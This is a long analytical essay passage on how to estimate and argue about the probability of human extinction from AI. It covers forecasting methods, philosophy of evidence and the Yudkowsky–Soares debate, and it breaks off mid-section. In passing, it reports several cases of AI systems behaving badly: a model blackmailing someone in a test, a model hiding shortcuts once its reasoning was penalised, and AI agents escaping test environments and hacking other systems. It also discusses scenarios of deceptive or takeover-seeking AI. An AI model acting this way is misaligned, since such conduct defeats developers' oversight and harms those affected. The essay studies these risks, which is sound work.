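Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to people making them as an academic exercise. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject. A probability can be part of that justification only if the forecaster can defend it to a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to do that, and argue that each fails for extinction by AI.

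The usual way to estimate a probability is to count how often the event happened in similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers, for example, count accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have tried extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to work out whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

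A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and what governments do about it, and there is no accepted theory of either.

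The remaining way to judge an estimate is by the forecaster's track record. Someone who has forecast elections well for years has earned some trust about the next election, but not about whether aliens will land. Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score on ordinary measures. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, and so turns a one-in-a-million risk into a one-in-a-hundred risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts for the logarithmic score to reliably show who was better, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a habit.

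That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the two people answer different questions, and because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. The second forecaster would expect ten of the thousand events to happen, and only about five would. But the point about elections and aliens still holds, because a thousand rare events in weather or finance would be poor evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting extinction.

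Narayanan and Kapoor then give reasons to think published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Stating a high p(doom) can show loyalty to the AI safety community. They also think scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because the rules so severely penalize calling something impossible.

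This last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. Reporting 3.4% is not an exaggeration, because the forecaster sees a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A list of upward biases can't show that the estimates are too high unless someone also looks for downward ones, which are easy to think of. Many AI researchers would have to give up well-paid and fascinating work if they thought it might kill everyone. Predicting the end of the world also sounds cranky, which most people want to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimation, but they find them less persuasive and leave them out, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom.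 That may be a good rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

Their advice to governments also seems to assume that the risk is small. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". A commenter on the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do so if the risk is high. If nobody knows the probability, the two requirements deserve equal weight. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a prediction about an event with no reference class.

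More fundamentally, their three ways of defending a probability leave out assessing arguments. A jury has no reference class for the crime in front of it and no mathematical theory to apply, yet some verdicts are far better supported than others. According to a review in Lawfare, the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The reviewer doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle these questions. Still, people can have better or worse reasons for their answers, and an estimate is badly supported if the person making it ignores good reasons.

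Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are valuable because they let people see who keeps being right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts about milestones, as Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, but a good track record on milestones doesn't help much with the extinction estimate itself.

Their argument still holds as a warning about how governments use these numbers. A median from a survey of researchers is not a measurement of the risk. It is fair to ask where a number came from, whether someone supports a law because the risk is 10% or opposes it because the risk is 0.01%.

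### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander had already defined the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) as arguing that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, that extinction by AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that we should go ahead with AI.

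Alexander looked for a better argument underneath and came up with three candidates. One is that things rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume AI won't. He objects that if a starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, nobody would have any experience of such a thing, but few people would conclude that it was safe. One can also choose precedents to suit the conclusion. None of a hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander says that in all of the roughly dozen cases where a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

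Another possible argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another thing the aliens might want. The last possible argument is that we should treat any unproven claim as false. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied whether it did.

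Alexander is less convincing about what to do instead. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, but that number, like the 1% he ridicules, depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "Extinction or not" gives 50%, while "extinction, survival under AI rule, or survival in freedom" gives 33%. Complete ignorance doesn't support any particular number. Alexander's own 33% estimate came from years of thinking about AI, and critics should examine that thinking.

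The starship example doesn't address one of Cowen's arguments. He argued that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who think about AI for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism. This is a good reason to distrust a vivid story, but it doesn't determine how far to lower an estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one can put probabilities on unique events. They think the current estimates for AI are bad, but that better ones might exist some day. They never say things will be fine, so they don't commit the fallacy in its pure form. They come closest to it when they test policies only against the possibility that the risk is negligible.

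### The Popperian objection

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. Some of his followers object in principle to putting any number on human extinction, because no observation could refute the number.

The Cosmos Institute develops this argument most fully. A p(doom) describes the speaker's confidence, and on the institute's account the speaker's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another. If someone swaps one route to doom for another and moves from 5% to 7.5%, nothing in the world can show that either number is wrong. The institute concludes that a claim that can't be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it. In its example, cardiologists look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, which would make us doubt the cardiologists.

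The cardiologists give us good reason to doubt that most people with extreme estimates have strong support for them, since those estimates can't all be right. They don't show that every estimate is equally arbitrary. The essay says that Andreessen's 0% must be a mistake, because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions nobody has tested. It judges how well the evidence supports his probability without waiting for the outcome, and we can judge 0.0001% or 99% in the same way.

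The objection also applies to far more than AI. If a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance of holding, neither outcome refutes that number. The essay accepts such forecasts because of the forecaster's record on other questions. So it requires only that something testable support each probability, not that the probability itself be refutable. An extinction estimate can partly meet that requirement, because it has to be consistent with the forecaster's beliefs about nearer events. For example, someone whose 30% estimate depends on AIs learning to deceive their developers has to lower it if AIs don't learn to do so.

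The essay recommends funding several approaches, preferring cheap and reversible measures, and setting thresholds for observable harm. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. But they still have to choose how much to spend, and a government that spends nothing on a danger has in effect judged it negligible.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The best-known charge that a particular theory of AI extinction is unfalsifiable came in November 2025 from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most human work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which says that present training methods will give AIs strange goals that nobody chose, and that once such AIs are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect.

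1. A theory about what training does to AIs should make predictions about today's AIs, since developers train them by those same methods.
2. Millions of people use these AIs daily, and hardly anyone catches one plotting against humanity.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour shows little, because developers trained the AI to act friendly.
4. If friendly behaviour can't count against the theory and only a future superintelligence could test it, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

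Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but believing in it without specific evidence would be silly. They call the method closer to theology than to science, because it involves reasoning at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist and ends in an apocalypse.

The cookie comparison is persuasive because we have a reference class of many coworkers, almost none of whom were poisoners. We have no such reference class for superintelligence. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line rebuttal on LessWrong, S.K. adds that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so even an AI that wanted to take over had nothing to gain by trying. If both theories predict good behaviour from weak AIs, that behaviour is hardly evidence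 for either.

Barnett and colleagues also examine six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence of "alien drives", including an AI that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They reply that these are all human vices, so the cases support the opposite theory. S.K. counters with behaviour that looks much less human, such as one model's obsession with spirals. Barnett and colleagues' reply is in tension with the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. If the six cases are evidence against the theory, then it does make predictions about present AIs, and the complaint would instead be that Yudkowsky and Soares don't give it up when those predictions fail.

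A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to Barnett and colleagues, arguing that some dangers can only appear in very capable systems, so it is silly to answer a logical argument about such systems by saying there is no empirical evidence yet. Another thought the book's argument was weaker than the best available version and wished the critics had answered that version instead. A third replied that it was reasonable to treat the book as the current statement of its authors' views.

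The charge is strongest against estimates near certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. People who understand training well enough to say that should be able to predict something surprising about the weaker AIs that the same training produces. Someone whose estimate is 10% claims only that the good behaviour of weak AIs isn't enough to rule out disaster from strong ones, and doesn't need a precise theory for that.

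Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether developers can fix problems as they go, and this can be tested. Barnett and colleagues point out that repeated testing and repair made cars and planes safe, and made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, because the fixes must then hold on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period with AIs about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. Evidence that fixes made on weaker AIs keep working as AIs become more capable would favour Barnett and colleagues, while evidence that the fixes mostly teach AIs to hide what they are doing would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. People can check this long before anyone dies, although they could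 mistake well-hidden misbehaviour for success.

### Whether low estimates are easier to test

Extinction would count much more heavily against a low estimate than survival counts against a high one. If AI kills everyone, the odds shift from A towards B by a factor of 0.2 / 0.001, or 200, while survival shifts them towards A by a factor of only 1.25. But nobody would be left to observe extinction, so in practice a low estimate gains a little support every year, whether or not it was reasonable.

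Using present-day data doesn't avoid the choice of reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That extrapolation would describe today's AI, not the future technology that people fear. A low estimate based on it still depends on the choice of reference class, as does a high estimate based on what humans did to other species.

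Some low estimates are no better supported than the high ones that sceptics complain about. In the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter gave a chance below 0.001% that a single human or AI would become more powerful than all others combined within ten years. When another participant called that wildly confident, the commenter admitted that the figure was "just a guess", though one they endorsed. A guess that an event has less than one chance in 100,000 needs strong support, because even a small chance of having misjudged the situation would raise the probability. If there is a 1% chance that the commenter's picture of AI is badly mistaken, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is at least 0.05%, fifty times the commenter's upper limit.

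Some reasons for a low estimate are easier to test than others. People who thought AI would progress slowly made a prediction that events have since contradicted, as the superforecasters' guesses about the Mathematical Olympiad showed. People who expect developers to keep control can say which failures in weaker systems would change their minds. But someone whose only reason is that the world has never ended before has made no prediction that anyone could check in time to act on the result.

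## When an estimate is unreasonably low or unreasonably high

Suppose Ines puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, and Tom puts it at 30%. They have read the same papers about AI, have each spent a year thinking about the question, and have nothing to gain from either estimate. Neither has contradicted themselves. Whether at least one of them must be unreasonable depends partly on how many estimates the same evidence can support, which philosophers dispute.

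### One right answer or several

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to any claim. Feldman defends it in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* with the example of a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, when only one of them can be guilty. The evidence against each suspect is also evidence that the other is innocent. Feldman concludes that the detective should suspend judgement, and that any other detective with the same evidence should too, so the two could not reasonably disagree about who did it.

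One reply is that the detectives might weigh the evidence differently. One thinks it matters more that Lefty embezzled money, the other that Righty may have had an affair. Feldman answers that the same question then arises about their weightings. If the detectives have reasons for them, they can compare those reasons, and if they don't, they have no good reason for their conclusions either.

Feldman recognises only three attitudes: belief, disbelief and suspending judgement. Uniqueness is harder to accept for probabilities, because it then implies that the evidence supports a single exact number. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) uses the example of the claim that there are more than three hundred elephants. No known principle of good reasoning, such as preferring the best explanation, determines exactly how confident we should be. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles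 that would, and failed. Uniqueness also implies that there is some smallest number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that a person must see before believing that all ravens are black. It is hard to see how anyone could work out that number just by being rational.

Schoenfield therefore defends permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can sometimes support several attitudes. In her version, what people should believe depends on their evidence and on their epistemic standards (how they get from evidence to beliefs), and more than one set of standards can be reasonable. She borrows the philosopher Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs though none of them seems irrational. They get the evidence that matters from books and papers they can all read. A defender of uniqueness could reply that their evidence must still differ, since no two people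 have had the same experiences. But if trips to different grocery stores counted as relevant, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has made more of those trips.

Roger White, who defends uniqueness, asks why a permissivist should bother to study the evidence. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, she could take a pill that gives her one of the two at random and end up with a permitted belief either way. Schoenfield replies that people think their own standards are more likely than others to lead to the truth. The pill might give the permissivist a belief that her standards don't support, or replace her standards with ones she now trusts less. She can't justify her standards without relying on them, but White has the same problem with his.

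Kelly, in *Online Papers*, also rejects uniqueness. He suggests that people may reasonably want different things from their beliefs. On the same evidence, someone who cares more about believing truths might give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who cares more about avoiding errors might give 60%. That could explain a ten-point gap, but hardly the one between Ines and Tom.

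The weakness of permissivism is that its defenders mostly argue from examples. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that they can't explain why some evidence permits several attitudes, or how many it permits. How many it permits matters most for extinction estimates, because permissivism helps Ines little if the permitted range runs from 5% to 40%.

### What this means for 0.1% and 30%

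If uniqueness is true, at most one of two people who disagree has the credence that the evidence supports, and probably neither does. But if the right number were 10%, someone at 9% would be wrong but not unreasonable, because no amount of care would let her tell the two numbers apart. So people who accept uniqueness still have to decide how large an error a careful person could make.

If permissivism is true, Ines and Tom can both be reasonable, as long as their standards are reasonable too. The two sides in the eight-week study also differed in their standards, specifically in how far they trusted precedent or theory. Permissivism allows such differences, but it doesn't imply that every set of standards is acceptable.

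Odds make it easier to see how much depends on the standards. Tom's 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and Ines's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, so his odds are about 430 times hers. Suppose they both learn something that is twice as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, both should double their odds, which takes Tom from 30% to 46% and Ines from 0.1% to 0.2%. She would need almost nine such discoveries, each independent of the others, to reach Tom's original estimate.

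We can therefore fairly ask Ines why precedent should outweigh theory by a factor of hundreds, and ask Tom why it shouldn't. Schoenfield is right that people eventually run out of such reasons, but most people who argue about AI have not reached that stage, and many have never stated their starting point.

A LessWrong debate about starting points made this mistake. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner started from a prediction market's 13% and put the risk at 2–20%. Zoellner argued that even if nobody in that market had heard the arguments for doom, together they would only double the odds, raising 13% to 30%. (Doubling the odds actually gives 23%.) A commenter agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete, but thought the arguments for survival were equally incomplete, and so started from 50%. A lack of evidence doesn't imply either 13% or 50%, because, as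 with Alexander's 50%, the starting number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The commenter's better suggestion was to discuss particular scenarios, including what kind of AI people will build and who will direct it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Whichever view of evidence is right, people with extreme estimates have to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Suppose Ines gets her 0.1% from an argument that developers will notice and fix dangerous behaviour in time. She is 90% confident in that argument, and thinks that the risk would be 10% if it failed. Her estimate should then be

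0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.09% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

This is eleven times the risk that her argument implies, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the argument implied no risk, she would have to be 99% sure it was right to get an estimate of 0.1%.

The same applies to high estimates. Someone might have 80% confidence in an argument that implies a 95% risk, and think that the risk would be 5% if the argument failed:

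0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 76% + 1% = 77%

People usually make this point against low estimates, because 0.1% grows elevenfold while 95% falls by less than a fifth. In percentage points, though, the low estimate rises by only one and the high one falls by eighteen. To stay at 95% after allowing for error, with the same 5% fallback, a person would need to be about 96% sure of an argument that implies about 99%.

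An estimate well below 1% can pass this test, but only if it rests on several arguments that are unlikely to fail together. If Ines has two independent arguments, each of which would justify an estimate of 0.1% if sound, and each is 90% likely to be sound, both will fail only 1% of the time, and her overall estimate should be about 0.2%. If the second would fail in half the cases where the first does, her overall estimate should be about 0.6%.

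From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* rejects the common intuition that an unprecedented disaster always deserves a probability of at least 1% or 5%. The chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for forty coins it is below one in a trillion. In many large systems, even complicated ones, probabilities are similarly close to 0 or 1 except under a narrow range of conditions.

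Disasters have no minimum probability, but a correct calculation that gives a very low one may not apply to the case at hand. If there is a 1% chance that someone has supplied two-headed coins, the chance of twenty heads is about 1%, ten thousand times higher than for fair coins. Even if the probabilities of outcomes in large systems tend towards 0 or 1, we still need a reason to think that the probability of extinction is near 0. From the New World offers a reason from economic history: earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all reached diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence. It argues that we should accept such a pattern until someone finds contrary evidence or a flaw in the method. That would be a good rule for a pattern with hundreds of similar cases, but this one has only a few, and none of the earlier technologies could do research.

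### Do the 10% figures need evidence?

Both 10% figures in Ines's calculation were made up. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to arguments that depend on such numbers. Thorstad (2025), *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, is mainly about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things we can do. The case for longtermism often depends on the claim that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for perhaps a million years. Thorstad had argued that this claim is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Some longtermists replied that even a 1% chance that it is true would be enough, since so many future lives would be at stake. He calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit, because the 1% comes with no new evidence.

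He makes three objections. First, anyone can describe a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs, but describing it doesn't make it 1% likely. Second, most such scenarios exclude one another, so no more than a hundred of them could each have a probability of 1%, and there are countless others. Third, someone who needs three independent claims to be true and gives each a 1% chance is left with a one-in-a-million chance that all three are true.

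Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said his numbers illustrated how expected value works and showed that a hypothesis can matter even if the case for it is inconclusive. He also thought the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. So both accept that the probability of a scenario depends on the reasons for believing it.

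Thorstad's objection does apply to Ines. If both 10% figures become 1%, her total is 0.11%, and she hardly has to change her estimate. The calculation requires a larger change only if there is evidence for figures nearer 10%.

The record of the 2022 superforecasters is some evidence about the 10% chance that Ines's argument is wrong. They also had reasons for their views, and still badly underestimated AI progress. If her argument depends on slow progress, 90% confidence in it looks too high, but their record matters much less if it depends on how hard it would be to kill every human being.

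Her estimate of a 10% risk if her argument fails is harder to support. The argument could fail without AI killing everyone. She has to base that estimate on whatever else she knows, including the arguments about training discussed below, and she shouldn't use 10% if none of that supports it. She also can't assume that the risk would still be 0.1%, because the failed argument was her reason for that number.

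Two of Thorstad's objections are weaker against estimates of AI extinction risk than against longtermism. The first is that a detailed story like the time of carols deserves a tiny probability. "AI causes extinction" is a broader claim that many different stories would make true. One commenter on the From the New World essay reached a low but nonzero estimate by adding up small chances of particular scenarios, such as a badly trained agent or a deliberate attack. The second objection is that a scenario with an enormous benefit can cancel one with an enormous loss. This applies to expected values but not to the probability of extinction. The possibility that AI prevents a pandemic is a reason to build it, but doesn't reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

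### Estimates made by multiplying steps

Many people estimate the risk by listing the steps that would all have to happen for AI to kill everyone, then multiplying their probabilities. Six steps at 50% each give 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Six steps at 80% give 26%. Few people could say whether to assign 50% or 80% to a vague claim about future AI, yet the choice changes the result by a factor of about seventeen.

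Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, follows him in dividing it into three mistakes. People don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough for the earlier ones having happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give every step a middling probability, which makes any event look unlikely if the list is long enough. Harms adds that the same habit can also produce alarming numbers. If a 99% chance of surviving AI feels about right to you for each of the next hundred years, that implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone in that time.

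The first mistake, treating related failures as independent, is the easiest to make without noticing. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and more advanced methods each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If it is hard, each has an independent 90% chance. Overall, each fails half the time, and multiplying gives a 25% chance that both fail. The real chance is 41%, the average of 1% if alignment is easy and 81% if it is hard. It is higher because if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance that the advanced methods also fail to 82%.

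A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of this kind in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each probability in the chain is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| More advanced methods do not align them either | 30% |
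| No near miss leads people to shut them down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The product is 2.6%. He doesn't find this reassuring, and thinks most people are more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash.

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it. Harms disagrees, because the blogger's reasons for trusting advanced methods include using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives, even though that step assumes reinforcement learning has already failed. The shutdown step also contains several smaller steps, since the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, unite and win, and then the ban has to last. Harms would use only two steps, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do.

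Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. Harms assumed that by "RLHF" the blogger meant only training on human ratings of an AI's answers. He later conceded that the blogger had probably used the term for ordinary alignment methods in general, in which case much of that part of the reply "may fall flat". He also counts a ban as support for the book's argument, since the book calls for one. But the chance that a ban prevents extinction should still lower an unconditional estimate of the risk.

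The 2.6% is still sensitive to small changes in the steps. If the five steps were 95%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 90%, the result would be 13%, though no step would have changed by more than twenty points. The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. The blogger estimates about another 8% risk that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so quoting 2.6% as the whole risk from AI understates his estimate about fourfold.

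A commenter objected to calling him confident, because he admits to being very unsure of his numbers. But a probability already includes that uncertainty. If he settles on 2.6%, he thinks humanity is 97.4% likely to avoid this disaster, however unsure he is of each step.

### How Liam Robins got from 31% to 2.76%

Liam Robins, another blogger, published an estimate of 2.76% in 2025. He considered eleven claims that, if true, might mean humanity survives, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. He gave nearly all of them a probability and combined them in a flowchart, which produced a 30.63% chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040. The long list of steps didn't lead to an especially low number, partly because he gave several of the reassuring claims only a 1% chance of being true.

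The low number came from three adjustments. He multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't act as if they were:

30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%

Robins called these Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Used correctly, his factors reduce odds of about 0.44 to about 0.04, which is a probability of 3.8%. The difference is small here only because his starting estimate was fairly low. One commenter noticed that his adjustments couldn't have produced anything above 9%. Even someone who began at 99% would end at 9%, whereas the correct answer is 90%.

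The objection that chains bias estimates downwards therefore applies better to Robins's adjustments than to his eleven claims. The adjustments overlap, since superforecasters, developers and officials may be calm for the same reasons, or because the other groups are calm. When the odds are calculated correctly, leaving out the adjustments for developers and officials gives about 6%, and leaving out only the one for superforecasters gives about 17%. A government official wrote in the comments that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about new risks. Robins's figure for superforecasters, 0.12%, was also unrepresentative, because it came from the hand-picked sceptics in the eight-week study.

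### The case for near certainty

In the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The book argues for the title's claim in four main steps.

1. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour, which doesn't let them choose its goals.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks.
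3. Once the AI is much smarter and has new options, it will pursue whatever goals it happens to have, and for nearly all goals it would do better without humans in its way.
4. A superintelligence would be able to get rid of humans, who would have no second chance to correct its goals.

Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of the conditional, though Yudkowsky avoids giving numbers. Harms attributes this pessimism to years of looking for solutions without finding any, and says that a non-expert who reads one short book and becomes as pessimistic as its authors is making an error. That is sensible advice, but it means the book alone doesn't justify near certainty. A long failed search is evidence that a problem is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many capable people searched and whether they looked in the right places.

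Bentham's Bulldog mainly attacks the second step. The book compares training with evolution, which "rewarded" our ancestors for having children and produced people who use contraception. Bentham's Bulldog objects that evolution couldn't plan ahead, while developers can train an AI in many unusual situations and check how it behaves. Harms agrees that this difference is important and sees some hope in it. But he doubts that developers can prepare an AI for technologies that don't exist yet, just as evolution couldn't prepare us for condoms. He also points out that an AI trained by slaveholders to say what they liked would learn to argue for slavery.

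These are good reasons to expect an AI's values to be imperfect, but the conclusion requires them to be fatal. An AI could have some bad moral opinions and still not want to kill anyone. Harms tries to close this gap with instrumental convergence. In most training tasks an AI does worse if it loses time or computing power, so training may teach it to want resources and safety for their own sake. That makes a dangerous AI plausible but not nearly certain, because the same training also rewards the AI for following instructions and stopping when told to, and nobody knows which tendency will generalise further.

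If each of the four steps has a 95% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has an 81% chance. For the conclusion to reach 96%, each step would need 99%. Other routes to extinction could raise the total, but each would need its own argument. Someone who finds the book mostly convincing could defend a 60% or 80% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence. An estimate above 95% requires an answer to nearly every objection, and the dispute over training is still open.

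Harms also sets a lower limit. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, if someone builds superintelligence, is "either overconfident or uninformed". Dividing Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% by his 90% chance that someone builds it gives 2.9%, which is below the limit. But Harms counts deaths from misuse as well as deaths by mistake. If most of the blogger's other 8% also involves superintelligence, his total is around 10%, which is above the limit.

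### The case for a low estimate

Justifying an estimate below 1% requires a positive reason to expect humanity to stay in control, not just flaws in the book's argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make arguments that could support such an expectation, though they don't give a probability of extinction. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence, and they want governments to invest in making society more resilient.

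A world like this would mostly affect the last two steps in Bentham's Bulldog's chain. If AI gains power over important systems only gradually, people have more time to notice near misses, and a resilient society is harder to destroy. Suppose the chance that no near miss leads to a shutdown falls from 40% to 10%, and the chance that the AI could defeat everyone falls from 80% to 20%. The product of all the steps then falls from 2.6% to 0.16%. Someone who is 90% confident in this picture, and accepts the original 2.6% if the picture is wrong, would estimate the risk at about 0.4%.

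So a careful person can arrive at a low estimate for misaligned AI. An estimate of one in 100,000 is much harder to justify, because it requires near certainty that institutions will behave as expected and that no AI will ever get around them. The case for a low estimate is weakest for an AI that acts without permission, because organisations can decide how fast they adopt AI but not whether somebody else's AI breaks into their computers.

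### What the events of 2026 should have changed

AI's progress in mathematics weakens any low estimate that relied on AI stalling. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, about the limits of efficient calculation, had been open since the late 1970s. AI may still run into diminishing returns, as technologies have historically, but that pattern is now weaker support for an estimate of 0.1%. Kapoor and colleagues need to revise their views less, because they expected rapid progress and see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

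AI research itself provides evidence of that gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that two models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. People who expected AI to be improving itself without help by now should expect it later, and lower any estimate of extinction risk within the next few years. This hardly affects the book's main argument, which doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses.

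Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic partly because people can read a model's written reasoning, which he thinks will stay honest as long as developers don't train on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The result supports his advice against training on the reasoning, but the accident is a reason to be less sure that developers will manage to follow it. The finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, which is mildly reassuring about models of its ability.

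Robins should reconsider how much he lowers his risk estimate because AI developers seem calm. In 2025 he could treat their behaviour as a sign that people with inside knowledge saw little danger, but Hubinger has since publicly warned of extinction while working at Anthropic. The companies are still building, which may justify part of the reduction, but Robins can no longer justify it by assuming that insiders see no serious risk.

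The shutdown step also had a small test during the year. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Neither company stopped building more capable models. Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of a shutdown at 60%, had told Harms that the smallest event he would expect to trigger one might be an AI committing murder or running a lasting criminal enterprise. The hacking fell short of that, so he can keep his estimate for now. If an AI does either and development continues, he should lower it.

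## How much other people's disagreement should change an estimate

Liam Robins cut his estimate by four fifths because superforecasters weren't worried. Many other people saw the same forecasts and kept their estimates unchanged. Neither response was based on a new fact about AI. Ines, who puts the risk at 0.1%, faces the same choice when she learns that someone as careful as Tom puts it at 30%.

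### Splitting a restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that you and four friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this for years, and when you disagree, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that you should think $45 is about as likely to be correct as $43.

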